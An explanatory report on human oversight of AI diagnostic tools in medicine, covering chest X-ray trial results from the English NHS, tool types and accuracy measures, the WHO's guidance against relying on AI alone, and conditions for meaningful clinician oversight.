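# Human oversight of AI diagnostic support and the WHO position against relying on AI alone

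## How AI diagnostic support enters a clinical decision

AI diagnostic support is software that uses artificial intelligence to suggest a diagnosis, flag a finding or estimate a risk for a clinician to consider. Most of it reads medical images. By 1 July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,524 AI tools for medicine, and 1,164 of them, about 76%, were for radiology, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for practising radiologists. Other tools calculate a patient's risk of an illness from their health record, and some clinicians now describe a case to a chatbot and ask for possible diagnoses.

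The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, holds that clinical decisions should not rest on AI diagnostic software without human oversight. How well that oversight works depends a good deal on when in the process the clinician sees the software's output and what kind of error the software tends to make.

### One chest X-ray, from request to treatment

Five hospital trusts in the English National Health Service (NHS) ran AI on chest X-rays between July 2023 and December 2024, in a randomised trial called LungIMPACT. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed 93,326 X-rays that general practitioners (GPs) had requested. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, interviewed the staff who worked with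 the software. An X-ray in such a hospital takes roughly this route, and a person can step in at nearly every stage:

1. The GP decides to request an X-ray. A GP who is worried enough can also refer the patient onward whatever the X-ray shows.
2. A radiographer takes the image, and can repeat a poor one or ask a colleague to look at it at once.
3. The AI software receives the image and returns a copy with the suspicious region marked, a label for each finding and, for some findings, a priority flag. Nobody intervenes in the individual case here, but people have chosen beforehand which findings raise the flag.
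4. A flagged X-ray moves up the reading queue. Staff can act on the flag immediately or leave the image waiting.
5. A radiologist, or a radiographer with training in interpretation, reads the image and writes the report. The reader can accept the AI finding, dismiss it, or report something the software did not mark.
6. The GP or a hospital clinician reads the report and decides whether to order a CT scan, which shows far more detail. The radiologist who reads the CT can confirm the suspicion or overturn it.
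7. A team of specialists meets to agree on a diagnosis and propose treatment, which the patient can accept or refuse.

The fifth step matters most. In LungIMPACT, the AI output and the radiology report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. Expert reviewers examined 26,505 of these disagreements and found that 21,511 needed no action. They recommended a CT scan for suspected lung cancer in 672, and 232 people in that group had the disease. The person reading the X-ray therefore had to pick out the few disagreements that mattered to the patient.

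An AI finding helps the patient only if somebody acts on it. Woznitza and colleagues also looked back at the 558 people who received a lung cancer diagnosis. Where the AI output and the report were both abnormal, the median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 38 days. For 53 patients the AI output was abnormal but the report was normal, and their median wait was 106 days. Some of those AI findings may have concerned something other than the tumour, since the comparison counted any abnormality. For another 22 patients the AI output was normal but the report was abnormal, and their median wait was 50 days.

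The later steps matter just as much. The trial switched the priority flag on for some days and off for others, but readers could see the AI output every day. With the flag on, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan stayed at 53 days, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza said the bottleneck was in the steps after reporting, not in the reporting itself.

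### Three kinds of tool

The software in LungIMPACT is an image classifier. Developers train such a program on many labelled images until it can assign new ones to categories such as "nodule" or "no nodule". The program then marks the image, usually adding a label or a score. Radiologists also call this kind of software computer-aided detection (CAD).

Image classifiers often mark harmless things as abnormal. On the X-rays where the AI and the report disagreed, the LungIMPACT software caught 85% of the opacities (pale patches in the lung) that expert reviewers confirmed, but it also marked an opacity on about 60% of the X-rays that had none. It made few false marks for widening of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, but caught only 29% of the real cases. These rates cover only the disputed X-rays and will look better across all X-rays, but they show that one product can be oversensitive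 to one finding and miss many cases of another.

A classifier of this sort also works from the image alone. One consultant radiologist told Stavropoulou and colleagues that the tool "is just saying there's a blob there", whereas a radiologist also weighs the patient's age, history and earlier X-rays. Another fault, shortcut learning, is harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists it as a typical error. The program learns to detect something that accompanies the disease in its training images, such as a chest drain already inserted to treat a collapsed lung, instead of the disease itself.

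Risk scores are calculated from data in the health record, such as blood results, vital signs, medicines and past diagnoses. A score often triggers an alert when it crosses a threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which a large American supplier of record systems built to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that its area under the curve was 0.63 when outside researchers tested it on patients in actual care. This means the model had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

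Such a score typically comes without an explanation. It can be wrong because the developers trained the model to predict something in the record as a stand-in for the illness, or because the hospital's patients and practices have changed since then. A doctor may well notice a single absurd score at the bedside, but a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of patients is much harder to see, and in the sepsis case routine use did not reveal the problem. Frequent false alerts also do harm, because staff stop reading them.

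Large language models (LLMs) are AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. A clinician types in a case, and the LLM returns a paragraph or two that lists possible diagnoses, gives some reasoning, and sometimes suggests the next test. Its characteristic errors are fluent but false statements, including invented facts and references. Its reasoning also leaves out any symptom the clinician didn't mention. Because the output is free text and can change when the same case is worded differently, two percentages can't summarize an LLM's accuracy as they can a nodule detector's.

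### Where AI sits in the workflow

The same software can do quite different jobs depending on when people see its output.

AI diagnostic support can triage cases, sorting them before anyone reads them, as the priority flag in LungIMPACT did. *Artificial Intelligence Platform Architecture for Hospital Systems*, a systematic review, describes a similar installation in which software scored chest X-rays for nodules, masses and enlargement at the root of the lung, and high-scoring X-rays went into a separate queue. A clinician still reads every case, so a wrong flag is more likely to cause delay than a missed diagnosis, although a patient with an unflagged cancer may wait longer.

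The clinician can also see the AI output while reading the image. This arrangement is the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, because the AI's mark is on the screen while the clinician is still forming a view.

An AI used as a second reader gives its result either after a clinician has reached an opinion or independently. Breast screening offers the clearest examples, because many European programmes already have two people read every mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening*, a study of 306,839 mammograms, tested two versions. In one, the AI result replaced the second human reading whenever it matched the first reader's decision to recall the woman or not. In the other, it did so only when both results were "do not recall". Any disagreement went to a second human reader. Both versions save a great deal of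 labour and leave many women with one human reader instead of two.

Finally, autonomous AI produces output that people act on without a clinician reviewing the individual case. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) reports that one such product, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, is used at more than 1,000 American sites.

These positions can overlap, as on LungIMPACT's flag-on days, when the software both sorted the queue and appeared on the reader's screen. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, describes AI triage that determines how many people will read a mammogram (in some variants, none). A hospital can also run the software in shadow mode, on real patients but without using the output in their care, to see how it behaves before anyone relies on it.

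Some hospitals in England already use AI software to analyse chest X-rays requested by GPs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technologies, lets them continue only if clinicians also review the X-rays and the software is used under a proper evaluation.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Three quantities describe how a yes-or-no tool performs in a group of people. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the disease, and it does not depend on the tool.

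Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester supply realistic numbers. They ran a chest X-ray product in shadow mode and compared three ways of choosing which of its 124 possible findings should raise a priority flag. The best of these had a sensitivity of 95.87% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79.11%, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. In LungIMPACT about 6 in every 1,000 X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis. Putting the two together for 1,000 patients whom GPs send for an X-ray gives this:

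| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 208 | 214 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 786 | 786 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity comes from the first column (5.75 of 6, which the table rounds up) and specificity from the second (786 of 994). The tool misses about one cancer in every 4,000 patients. It also flags 208 of the 994 people without lung cancer, so about 3% of the people it flags have the disease. Some of the others will have something else worth treating.

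The zero in the table is unrealistically low. The Manchester sensitivity comes from patients whose cancer was visible on the X-ray, but X-rays reveal only about four in five lung cancers, according to UCLH. So of six patients with cancer, one probably has an X-ray that doesn't show it. In LungIMPACT, the AI classed the X-ray as abnormal, for any reason, in 503 of the 558 people with cancer (90%).

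Staff can trade one quantity against the other. If more findings raise the flag, sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down.

### Why an accurate tool can fail in a different hospital

Prevalence alone can change how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, moves to a specialist clinic where 100 of every 1,000 patients have lung cancer. It flags 96 of them, along with 188 people who do not have it, so about a third of the flags are right instead of 3%. A doctor who learned in the clinic how much to trust a flag would badly misjudge one in general practice. Differences in prevalence on this scale are ordinary. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for the share of chest X-rays that show any abnormality.

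Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the mix of patients, because each is an average across groups for which a tool may perform differently. Suppose a tool catches 95% of cases in one group of patients and 60% in another. If the first group makes up nine-tenths of the test population, the published sensitivity is 91.5%. In a hospital where the groups are equal in size, it drops to 77.5%, even though the software is the same. Hekler and Buettner raise a similar concern about skin lesion software, listing gaps in performance across skin colours as a barrier to a Google product.

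The same paper also names dependence on particular scanners as an obstacle for a tool that detects prostate cancer on tissue slides. Google's system for diabetic eye disease was highly accurate in validation but then ran into poor image quality, weak internet connections and clinic routines that did not suit it. IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments, reached hundreds of hospitals worldwide before IBM discontinued it in 2022. Its training relied on synthetic cases and favoured one institution's practice, and its advice transferred poorly to others.

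Hospitals often buy a tool with little evidence of how it will perform locally. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices, only 22 of which had been tested in a randomised controlled trial. A local trial run, like the one in Manchester, lets a hospital check how the tool performs before it affects patients.

### How many clinicians use these tools

AI imaging tools are now routine in British radiology. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, and 58% used it to help identify features on scans. The figures come from a census answered by every department's clinical director. But they count departments, so a department where one radiologist uses one tool counts the same as one that runs AI on every scan.

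AI use is common among doctors in general, but much less common for diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 72% of US physicians used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The headline figure of 81% also includes doctors who were unsure which tools their practice had. The most common use was summarizing research and care standards, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

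*Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 UK GPs, in which 52% said they used generative AI in clinical work, up from 25% a year earlier. Most users wanted help with letters and notes, but 28% of them, or about one in seven of all respondents, used it for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Among GPs who used generative AI, locums, who fill in at practices for short periods, were the most likely to use it for differential diagnosis, at 47% compared with 21% of GP partners. The respondents were a convenience sample from a website for doctors, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

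## What the World Health Organization says about relying on AI alone

The WHO's position on AI and diagnosis comes from several texts rather than a single rule. It published them between 2021 and 2026 for different readers. The longest is the 2021 ethics guidance, reissued as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). The ITU (International Telecommunication Union) is the UN agency for communications technology. The WHO then published *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) and a second volume of ethics guidance, on generative AI, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024).

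The WHO's plainest wording is in *External facing* (2026), a much shorter text that lists permitted and forbidden uses of AI. The list, which the WHO posted on its AI portal in January 2026, puts "Relying solely on AI for clinical decisions without human oversight" under the heading "Not Allowed". This appears to be a rule for the WHO's own workforce rather than a worldwide prohibition, and none of the four texts binds a government or a hospital.

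| Text | Intended readers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidance, 2021 | Health ministries first, then developers, hospitals and clinicians | Advice |
| Regulatory considerations, 2023 | Regulators, developers, manufacturers and health practitioners | A list of points to consider |
| Guidance on generative AI, 2024 | WHO member states, with recommendations for companies and health services too | Advice |
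| List of AI uses, 2026 | Apparently WHO staff and contractors | Workplace rule |

### "Full control" in the 2021 guidance

A group of 20 experts in public health, medicine, law, human rights, technology and ethics prepared the 2021 guidance. Outside reviewers, including one from the World Medical Association, also read it. The group agreed on six principles, and the first is to protect human autonomy. The group wrote that people should "remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions".

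The word "full" appears only in the main text. The executive summary and the box that restates the principles in the 2024 guidance both use "in control". The WHO gives no reason for the difference. It may only be editorial, but the stronger wording is much harder to reconcile with what the group wrote elsewhere about delegating decisions.

The human in control can be a patient as well as a doctor. In medical ethics, autonomy usually means the patient's right to decide about their own care, and the group wanted AI to help people make informed decisions "whether they be medical providers or patients". It therefore advised ministries to let patients refuse AI and to ensure they get clear information about recommendations based on it. A clinician who checks every output but never tells the patient about the software would satisfy only part of the principle.

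The group said that how much oversight is necessary "may depend on the risks associated with an AI system", so a low-risk tool can have lighter supervision. But it also said oversight "should always be meaningful", which rules out supervision that is only a formality.

The group describes "meaningful" oversight in rather abstract terms, saying it should include "effective, transparent monitoring of human values and moral considerations". That phrase does not mention checking whether a diagnosis is right, or the time and skill a person needs to do so. An annex for health ministries is closer to clinical practice, advising them to specify what information a clinician should receive to "make an independent judgement about an AI result or outcome".

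### How people are supposed to keep control

The group suggested several practical means of keeping control. It introduced them with the words "could include", so they are examples and not requirements.

People can decide, before any individual case, whether to use AI for a particular kind of decision at all. This choice can be quite specific. The software in LungIMPACT missed most cases of a widened mediastinum on the disputed X-rays, so a hospital might reasonably use it for lung opacities and ignore it for the mediastinum.

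They can also vary how much discretion the human has. A radiology department might let software reorder the reading queue without approval but require a person to write every report. The guidance has no scale matching risk to discretion, so the hospital or the regulator has to work one out.

A third suggestion is for developers to build software that, "when appropriate", ranks several options instead of giving a single answer. A ranked list shows the clinician that there are alternatives, and it suits a differential diagnosis much better than it suits a yes-or-no finding on an image. However, the right answer may be missing from the list. The group also asked how to judge a physician who picks the wrong option from the software's list, but did not answer the question.

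The group expected these practices to ensure that a clinician can override the AI and that people can restrict the machine's autonomy and make it "intrinsically reversible". The guidance does not define "intrinsically reversible", but it probably means that whoever hands a decision to a machine must be able to take it back. It can hardly refer to medical consequences, since a patient cannot recover the weeks lost after a false all-clear.

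"Ensure" is too strong here, because a clinician may be free to override the software but have no reason to think it is wrong in a given case. The 2024 guidance adds that clinicians who lose their skills may no longer be able to challenge an algorithm confidently.

The 2021 group did recognise the difficulty of "peer disagreement", in which a doctor and an AI system, both competent, reach different conclusions. Two doctors can question each other, but a doctor cannot reason with an algorithm, and there is no clear rule for deciding who is right. The AI adds little if the doctor ignores it, but giving way to it may undermine the doctor's authority and weaken their accountability. The many disagreements in LungIMPACT show how often this problem can come up.

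The group recommended validating the systems continuously and educating the people who use them. It did not insist that doctors understand how an algorithm reaches its result, noting that medicine already uses some treatments whose mechanism nobody understands. The group wrote that it may matter more to explain how a system was validated and whether a particular use falls within the limits where it performs reliably. Clinicians also need to know what data the developers used for training, who built the model and which variables it uses. This is a sensible standard. A GP could use it to reject a tool tested only on patients in a specialist clinic, although it would not help much with a single puzzling result.

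### Human warranty

"Human warranty" is the group's term for supervision of the AI system as a whole. Patients and clinicians evaluate the technology during development and deployment, at what the guidance calls "points of human supervision". Some of these points are upstream of the algorithm, where people choose the data and the purpose, and others are downstream, where its results reach patients.

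The idea came from France. According to the WHO, a revision of the French bioethics law, endorsed in 2019, set standards for human supervision that require patients and clinicians to evaluate AI at critical points. The WHO's version works in roughly this way:

1. Health professionals, patients and designers discuss where the critical points are.
2. They check at those points whether the algorithm is still medically effective and ethically responsible, and whether people can question it.
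3. A regulator or other supervisory authority validates the work.

The shadow-mode run in Greater Manchester could be one such point if patients helped set it up. A regular review of cases the software missed might be another.

Human warranty serves a different purpose from a second look at one patient's scan. Supervisors who examine thousands of results can notice a decline in the AI's performance that individual doctors would miss. But they work from samples and averages, usually after the fact, so they will rarely catch an error in time to help the patient affected.

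The guidance does not specify how many supervision points there should be, how often people should return to them, or who can switch the software off after a bad result. A hospital could therefore hold one meeting before installation and call it human warranty. A national law or a regulator would have to supply these details to prevent that.

### The exception for decisions that AI makes better

In a later chapter on ethical challenges, the same group accepted that using AI to make "specific, well-defined decisions" could be "entirely justified" if "compelling clinical evidence" showed that it performed the task better than a human.

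The argument for this exception is that relying on humans can harm patients. Humans can make worse, less fair and more biased decisions than a machine. The group cited a US National Academy of Sciences finding that 5% of American adults who seek health advice receive a wrong diagnosis. If a machine can do a task faster and more accurately, keeping the task for humans means that some patients will suffer "avoidable morbidity and mortality" with no benefit to them.

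The exception applies only to well-defined questions, such as whether a photograph of the retina shows diabetic eye disease. A general chatbot that lists possible causes of a patient's tiredness, weight loss and cough would fall outside it, because what causes those symptoms is not a well-defined question.

The guidance also sets a demanding standard of evidence. It does not define "compelling", but its annex for ministries calls for prospective "randomized trials" and does not accept tests on existing laboratory datasets as a substitute. According to the analysis that Hekler and Buettner cite, few authorised devices have been through such a trial. A trial would also have to compare a human with the software working alone, but many trials study clinicians who use the software as an aid.

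By "better than a human", the group meant machines with greater sensitivity and greater specificity. A program that finds more cancers but sends many more healthy people for scans is not simply better, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found. The comparison also depends on which human is the standard, since a specialist in a teaching hospital and a general doctor without a radiologist set very different ones.

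### Does the exception fit with "full control"?

Whether the exception contradicts the principle depends on what people are supposed to control. It does if "full control of medical decisions" means that a clinician approves each decision about each patient. Parts of the guidance read that way. The annex for hospitals and clinicians says, "The information derived by an AI technology must be interpreted by a clinician", and the one for ministries says that AI should empower medical professionals "rather than replace them". Neither sentence includes an exception for a tool that outperforms people.

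Control could also mean that people choose which decisions to delegate, watch the results and can stop the system. The exception and most of the practical means fit this meaning quite well. A group that wants to restrict machine autonomy and make it reversible must expect machines to have some. The autonomy principle requires that "any extension of machine autonomy not undermine human autonomy", which suggests that some extension is acceptable. The WHO has also acted on this reading by recommending that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening.

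The second reading is therefore the better one for the guidance as a whole, but it allows results that no clinician sees or can override. Suppose a hospital lets software clear X-rays as normal without a human reader, and the software clears one that shows an early cancer. The hospital still controls its policy and can withdraw the software the next day, but nobody was in control of that patient's diagnosis, at least not in the ordinary sense.

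The exception is compatible with human control of the system but not with full human control of every medical decision, and the group did not say which kind of control it meant. The exception also has less standing than the principle, because it appears in a discussion of benefits and challenges, while human control is the first of the six principles and appears again in the annexes.

The group may have felt little pressure to settle the matter in 2021. It saw "signs of full delegation of routine medical functions to AI" but thought medical AI was unlikely ever to be fully autonomous, and expected it to work only under certain conditions or with human back-up. That may still be right for medicine as a whole, but it is harder to maintain for single tasks now that autonomous AI checks retinal photographs in the United States.

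### What the 2023 text adds

The 2023 publication is mostly about proving that a product works and keeping records of it. Its foreword warns of systems "being rapidly deployed without a full understanding" of how they may perform. The text covers 18 considerations in six areas:

- documentation and transparency
- risk management over the life of the product
- intended use and validation
- data quality
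- privacy and data protection
- engagement and collaboration

Human oversight is not one of the six topics, though some of them support it. If a developer records the medical purpose and clinical context in advance, the clinician can check a particular use against that record. Monitoring a product after it goes on sale can serve as a supervision point downstream of the algorithm.

The WHO's web page for *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* describes the overview as "not intended as guidance, as a regulatory framework or policy". The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did call it guidance when it came out in October 2023, saying that "This new guidance will support countries to regulate AI effectively" (UN News, *AI shows 'great promise for health' but regulation is key*, 2023). The web page's description is the safer one to follow. A working group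 of regulators, policy-makers, academics and companies wrote the text as a resource, and countries can take from it whatever they find useful.

### Generative AI and uncritical reliance

The 2024 guidance covers large multi-modal models (LMMs), the WHO's term for generative AI that accepts one or more kinds of input, such as text and images, and produces varied outputs. The term includes LLMs. The WHO issued the guidance on 18 January 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance* (2024). BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025) gives the year as 2025, but the text has a 2024 copyright. The WHO's overview of its AI work, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, lists one guidance document on LMMs and no second edition.

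The WHO describes five risks of using large multi-modal models in diagnosis and care: automation bias, wrong or biased answers, poor data, loss of skill and problems with informed consent. Its concern about automation bias is that "a clinician may overlook errors that should have been spotted by a human". In its 2021 guidance, the WHO had already warned physicians not to "simply rubber-stamp the recommendation of a machine".

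The WHO thinks LMMs make the problem worse because their mistakes are hard to see. Developers train these models to produce "information that looks like facts", so a false answer reads like a true one. The answers also sound authoritative, and many users accept them without question. Some diagnoses may have no confirmatory test that would expose the error.

The WHO cites one study in which LLMs summarised a simple set of facts and invented material between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures are for 2023 models and are a poor guide to current ones. But the argument against relying on AI alone doesn't depend on them, because people who use a model that errs less often have fewer chances to learn that it makes mistakes.

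The WHO offers less evidence about clinicians in this passage. It relies on its own 2021 guidance for the general claim, but also cites experiments in which chatbots influenced people's moral judgements even though they knew the advice came from a chatbot. These experiments suggest that labelling advice as AI-generated is not enough to protect users, but judging a moral dilemma is quite different from reading a chest X-ray.

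One passage goes further than the 2021 text. The WHO wants impact assessments to keep "humans in the loop" and so avoid automated decision-making. Its examples of such decision-making include a health-care provider who "relies uncritically on the output of an LMM". On this view, if a doctor copies a chatbot's diagnosis into the record without questioning it, the decision is automated even if the doctor signs it.

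The 2024 guidance also applies ethical principles and human rights to every technology, however small its risk or large its benefit, and does not let developers escape scrutiny by calling an algorithm low-risk. This is consistent with the 2021 position that the amount of oversight may vary but oversight must always be meaningful. The expert group declined to say whether every general-purpose model should undergo a formal risk or rights assessment, regardless of its eventual use.

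The recommendations that bear most directly on oversight concern people and institutions:

- Health ministries and universities should train clinicians in how LMMs reach their outputs, the limits of that understanding, and methods for avoiding automation bias.
- Governments should help health professionals and patients to take part in "human oversight colleges", which would see that clinical LMMs are used appropriately and do not undermine patients' rights.
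- Independent third parties should audit LMMs after release when health services deploy them on a large scale, and the results should be public.
- Organisations that deploy an LMM should keep it out of settings where they know its training data make it unsuitable.

The "colleges" are closely related to human warranty. The WHO credits the suggestion to David Gruson, a French participant in its expert group. As with human warranty, it does not explain how the colleges would work, and it does not say whether their members could order a hospital to stop using a tool. The training recommendation likewise includes methods for avoiding automation bias but does not describe any.

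### How advice could become binding

The WHO cannot impose these recommendations, so their effect depends on governments. Baker McKenzie notes that governments have the primary responsibility for setting standards for LMMs. They can write the recommendations into law, or assign a regulator to assess LMMs before health services use them. They can also put conditions in purchasing contracts, for example on risk assessment and external audits. These conditions would bind a hospital that signed the contract. The WHO considers this approach especially useful in countries without relevant laws or a well-funded regulator.

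The 2021 group wanted governments to go further and "ban or restrict" AI that endangers human rights or that someone wants to introduce in unprepared settings. A government that ignores this advice may still be violating human rights law, which binds states independently of the WHO's guidance. But that law does not impose a general duty to have a clinician review each AI result.

The WHO recommends that governments prevent the experimental use of unapproved LMMs for clinical decisions outside authorised trials, but some GPs in the UK already use generative AI for differential diagnosis. Some of them may use approved products. Others may use general chatbots, whose regulatory position is unclear. A regulator quoted by the WHO thinks a general-purpose LMM is unlikely to count as a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A doctor could therefore use such a product for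 the purpose that worries the WHO while its developer remains outside the rules for medical devices.

### Use case UC39 and the WHO's own staff

The sentence about relying solely on AI is in entry UC39, which allows staff to use AI "to assist healthcare professionals in diagnosing diseases and recommending treatments". The entry forbids sole reliance on AI without oversight because "human oversight ensures accuracy and patient safety". It also calls for cross-checking the output and following the WHO Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct.

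The entry appears to address the WHO's workforce. The portal also carries Information Note 09/2025, which, according to the WHO's *Guidance on using Artificial Intelligence in the workplace* (2025), gives organisation-wide guidance to "all workforce members and contractors". The note covers WHO devices and personal devices used for work. A WHO (2026) notice about the second version of the workplace guidelines explains that staff had been using unvetted public AI tools, which put data and the organisation's reputation at risk.

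The clinical rule in UC39 looks very much like a standard office rule with a medical example. Entry UC003 in the WHO's *Internal facing* (2026), which covers trip reports, briefing notes and presentations, prohibits "Relying solely on AI-generated content without human oversight", almost word for word the prohibition in UC39. In the internal part of the same numbered series, WHO (2026) also tells readers not to register for public AI services with an office email address and not to automate performance reviews.

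Some evidence suggests that UC39 applies beyond WHO's own work. It belongs to the "External facing" group, where other entries forbid using AI to replace human doctors in telemedicine "without proper oversight", or to diagnose mental health conditions without human oversight (WHO, 2026). Few WHO employees run telemedicine clinics. But another entry in the group covers interpretation at meetings with external participants, so "external" probably describes WHO work that affects outsiders. Nothing in the entries extends them to hospitals or member states, and a list of workplace rules would be an odd place to regulate either.

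UC39 is still useful evidence of what the WHO considers acceptable, and it is consistent with the longer texts. It is less useful as a definition because it does not repeat the 2021 requirement that oversight be meaningful. Without that requirement, a clinician who glances at a result for two seconds and signs it has arguably provided "human oversight" and would pass the test as written. The explanation in the mental health entry is stricter, stating that "diagnoses should be made by qualified professionals". Overseeing an AI diagnosis is a different job from making the diagnosis, but the list uses both standards without explaining the difference.

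The stated reason is also overstated, because human oversight may improve accuracy but cannot ensure it. In LungIMPACT, qualified readers reported some X-rays as normal even though the AI had classified them as abnormal, and the patients were later found to have lung cancer.

UC39 also does not settle the status of the 2021 exception. A well-tested program with a serious human warranty could make a narrow decision alone and still comply if "human oversight" includes supervision of the whole system, but not if it means review of each patient's result. The word "solely" does not resolve the question, because a hospital that monitors its software closely does not rely on the software alone, even when no clinician reviews the individual case.

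### What European countries have done

The WHO acknowledges in an overview of its AI work that national rules are lagging, describing "a significant pacing gap, with technology outpacing legal frameworks". In a survey by the WHO regional office for Europe, published in November 2025, only a quarter of countries had allocated funding to implement their priorities for AI in health.

When the same survey asked countries why they were adopting AI, 98% cited improving patient care, 92% reducing pressure on the workforce, and 90% efficiency and productivity. The last two motives can conflict with the WHO's own advice, because meaningful oversight takes clinicians' time. A health service that buys software because it has too few radiologists will struggle to give the remaining ones longer to check each result. The regional office also observed that patients expect their doctor or nurse to be accountable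 for mistakes. That expectation will be hard to meet if clinicians save time by checking the software's results less.

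## What makes human oversight meaningful, and what the law requires

The WHO wants meaningful oversight but gives little detail about what a person needs to provide it. In this report, meaningful human oversight means oversight by a person who has the authority, information, skill and time to notice a wrong output and change the decision. A signature on an AI report shows only that someone had the authority. Researchers have set out more exact conditions, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written their own versions, which omit some of those conditions.

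### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what happens because of its output. A radiologist who can delete an AI finding and write a different report has this power.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, which includes the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their likely consequences.
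- **Self-control.** The overseer can act on their own decisions and keep their attention on the task.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants what the role requires and is willing to make the effort.

An overseer is effective "if and only if" all four conditions are present, so having more of one can't make up for lacking another. A doctor who understands the software perfectly but receives its result after the hospital has discharged the patient is not providing effective oversight. The conditions can also fail together. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a seizure, which takes away a person's self-control and may also take away their power and knowledge.

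How much power and knowledge an overseer needs depends on the context. Someone supervising software that only reorders a reading queue needs less of both than someone whose approval closes the case. An overseer who meets all four conditions is in a position to catch errors but can still miss them, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour.

Causal power and epistemic access are also the usual conditions for holding someone morally responsible, and people seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, not how well they did the job, but it suggests that a hospital can't expect clinicians to feel answerable for an outcome if it gives them no real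 options.

Employers influence an overseer's self-control and intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, connects the four conditions to the overseer's daily work. It recommends a stimulating task, some autonomy, a chance to master the system and a role that people can identify with. It acknowledges that good design won't stop someone with a conflicting interest from overseeing badly.

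### Control by people who are not at the screen

The conditions above describe a particular person whose job is oversight. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead asked what would still count as human control over autonomous weapons, which may act when nobody is steering them. Their answer has two parts, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One way to test this is to change a reason and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose an X-ray shows a small shadow in the lung. If the shadow was the same size five years ago, a doctor has good reason to leave it alone. A classifier that is given only today's image can't respond to that reason, but a classifier and a radiologist with the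 old X-ray can respond to it together. So it makes sense to apply the test to the whole arrangement of people and software.

Tracing means that an outcome can be linked to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person may work far from the patient. An engineer who sets the threshold for a flag can have more control over the results than the clinician who clicks on the flag.

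This account is more permissive than the four conditions in one respect, because a system could satisfy it without anyone reviewing each case. It therefore fits the reading of the WHO guidance in which people choose what to delegate and monitor the results. It is also more demanding, because having a qualified person at the end of the process isn't enough if that person's reasons never affect the output.

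### Two clinicians with the same authority

In the first of two invented cases, a radiologist reads an X-ray of a 67-year-old smoker with a cough. The AI has marked an opacity in the right lung. The radiologist knows from a local test that this product marks many harmless opacities, so she opens an X-ray from 2021 and finds the same shadow, unchanged. She reports an old scar. The check takes several minutes, and nobody objects.

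In the second case, a clinician at another hospital has an hour to approve 120 reports drafted by AI, or 30 seconds for each. The screen shows the draft's text and buttons to approve or reject it. The image is two clicks away. Earlier scans are in a separate system that takes a minute to open. The clinician may reject as many drafts as he likes.

| Condition | Radiologist with the earlier scan | Clinician with the queue |
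|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can rewrite the report | Can reject any report |
| Epistemic access | Has the image, the earlier scan and local test results | Has little more than the text of the draft |
| Self-control | Sets her own pace | Attentive at first, probably less so later |
| Fitting intentions | Wants the right diagnosis | Wants the right diagnosis |

The clinician lacks epistemic access in the second case. He has real power to reject drafts, but he can't tell which ones he should reject. Fatigue will make this worse, but it isn't the root cause, because a rested colleague with the same screen and the same 30 seconds couldn't compare the scans either. The clinician needs the image, the earlier scans and enough time to look at them, and more authority wouldn't help. Time is not one of the four conditions, but it limits how much of the available information a person can use.

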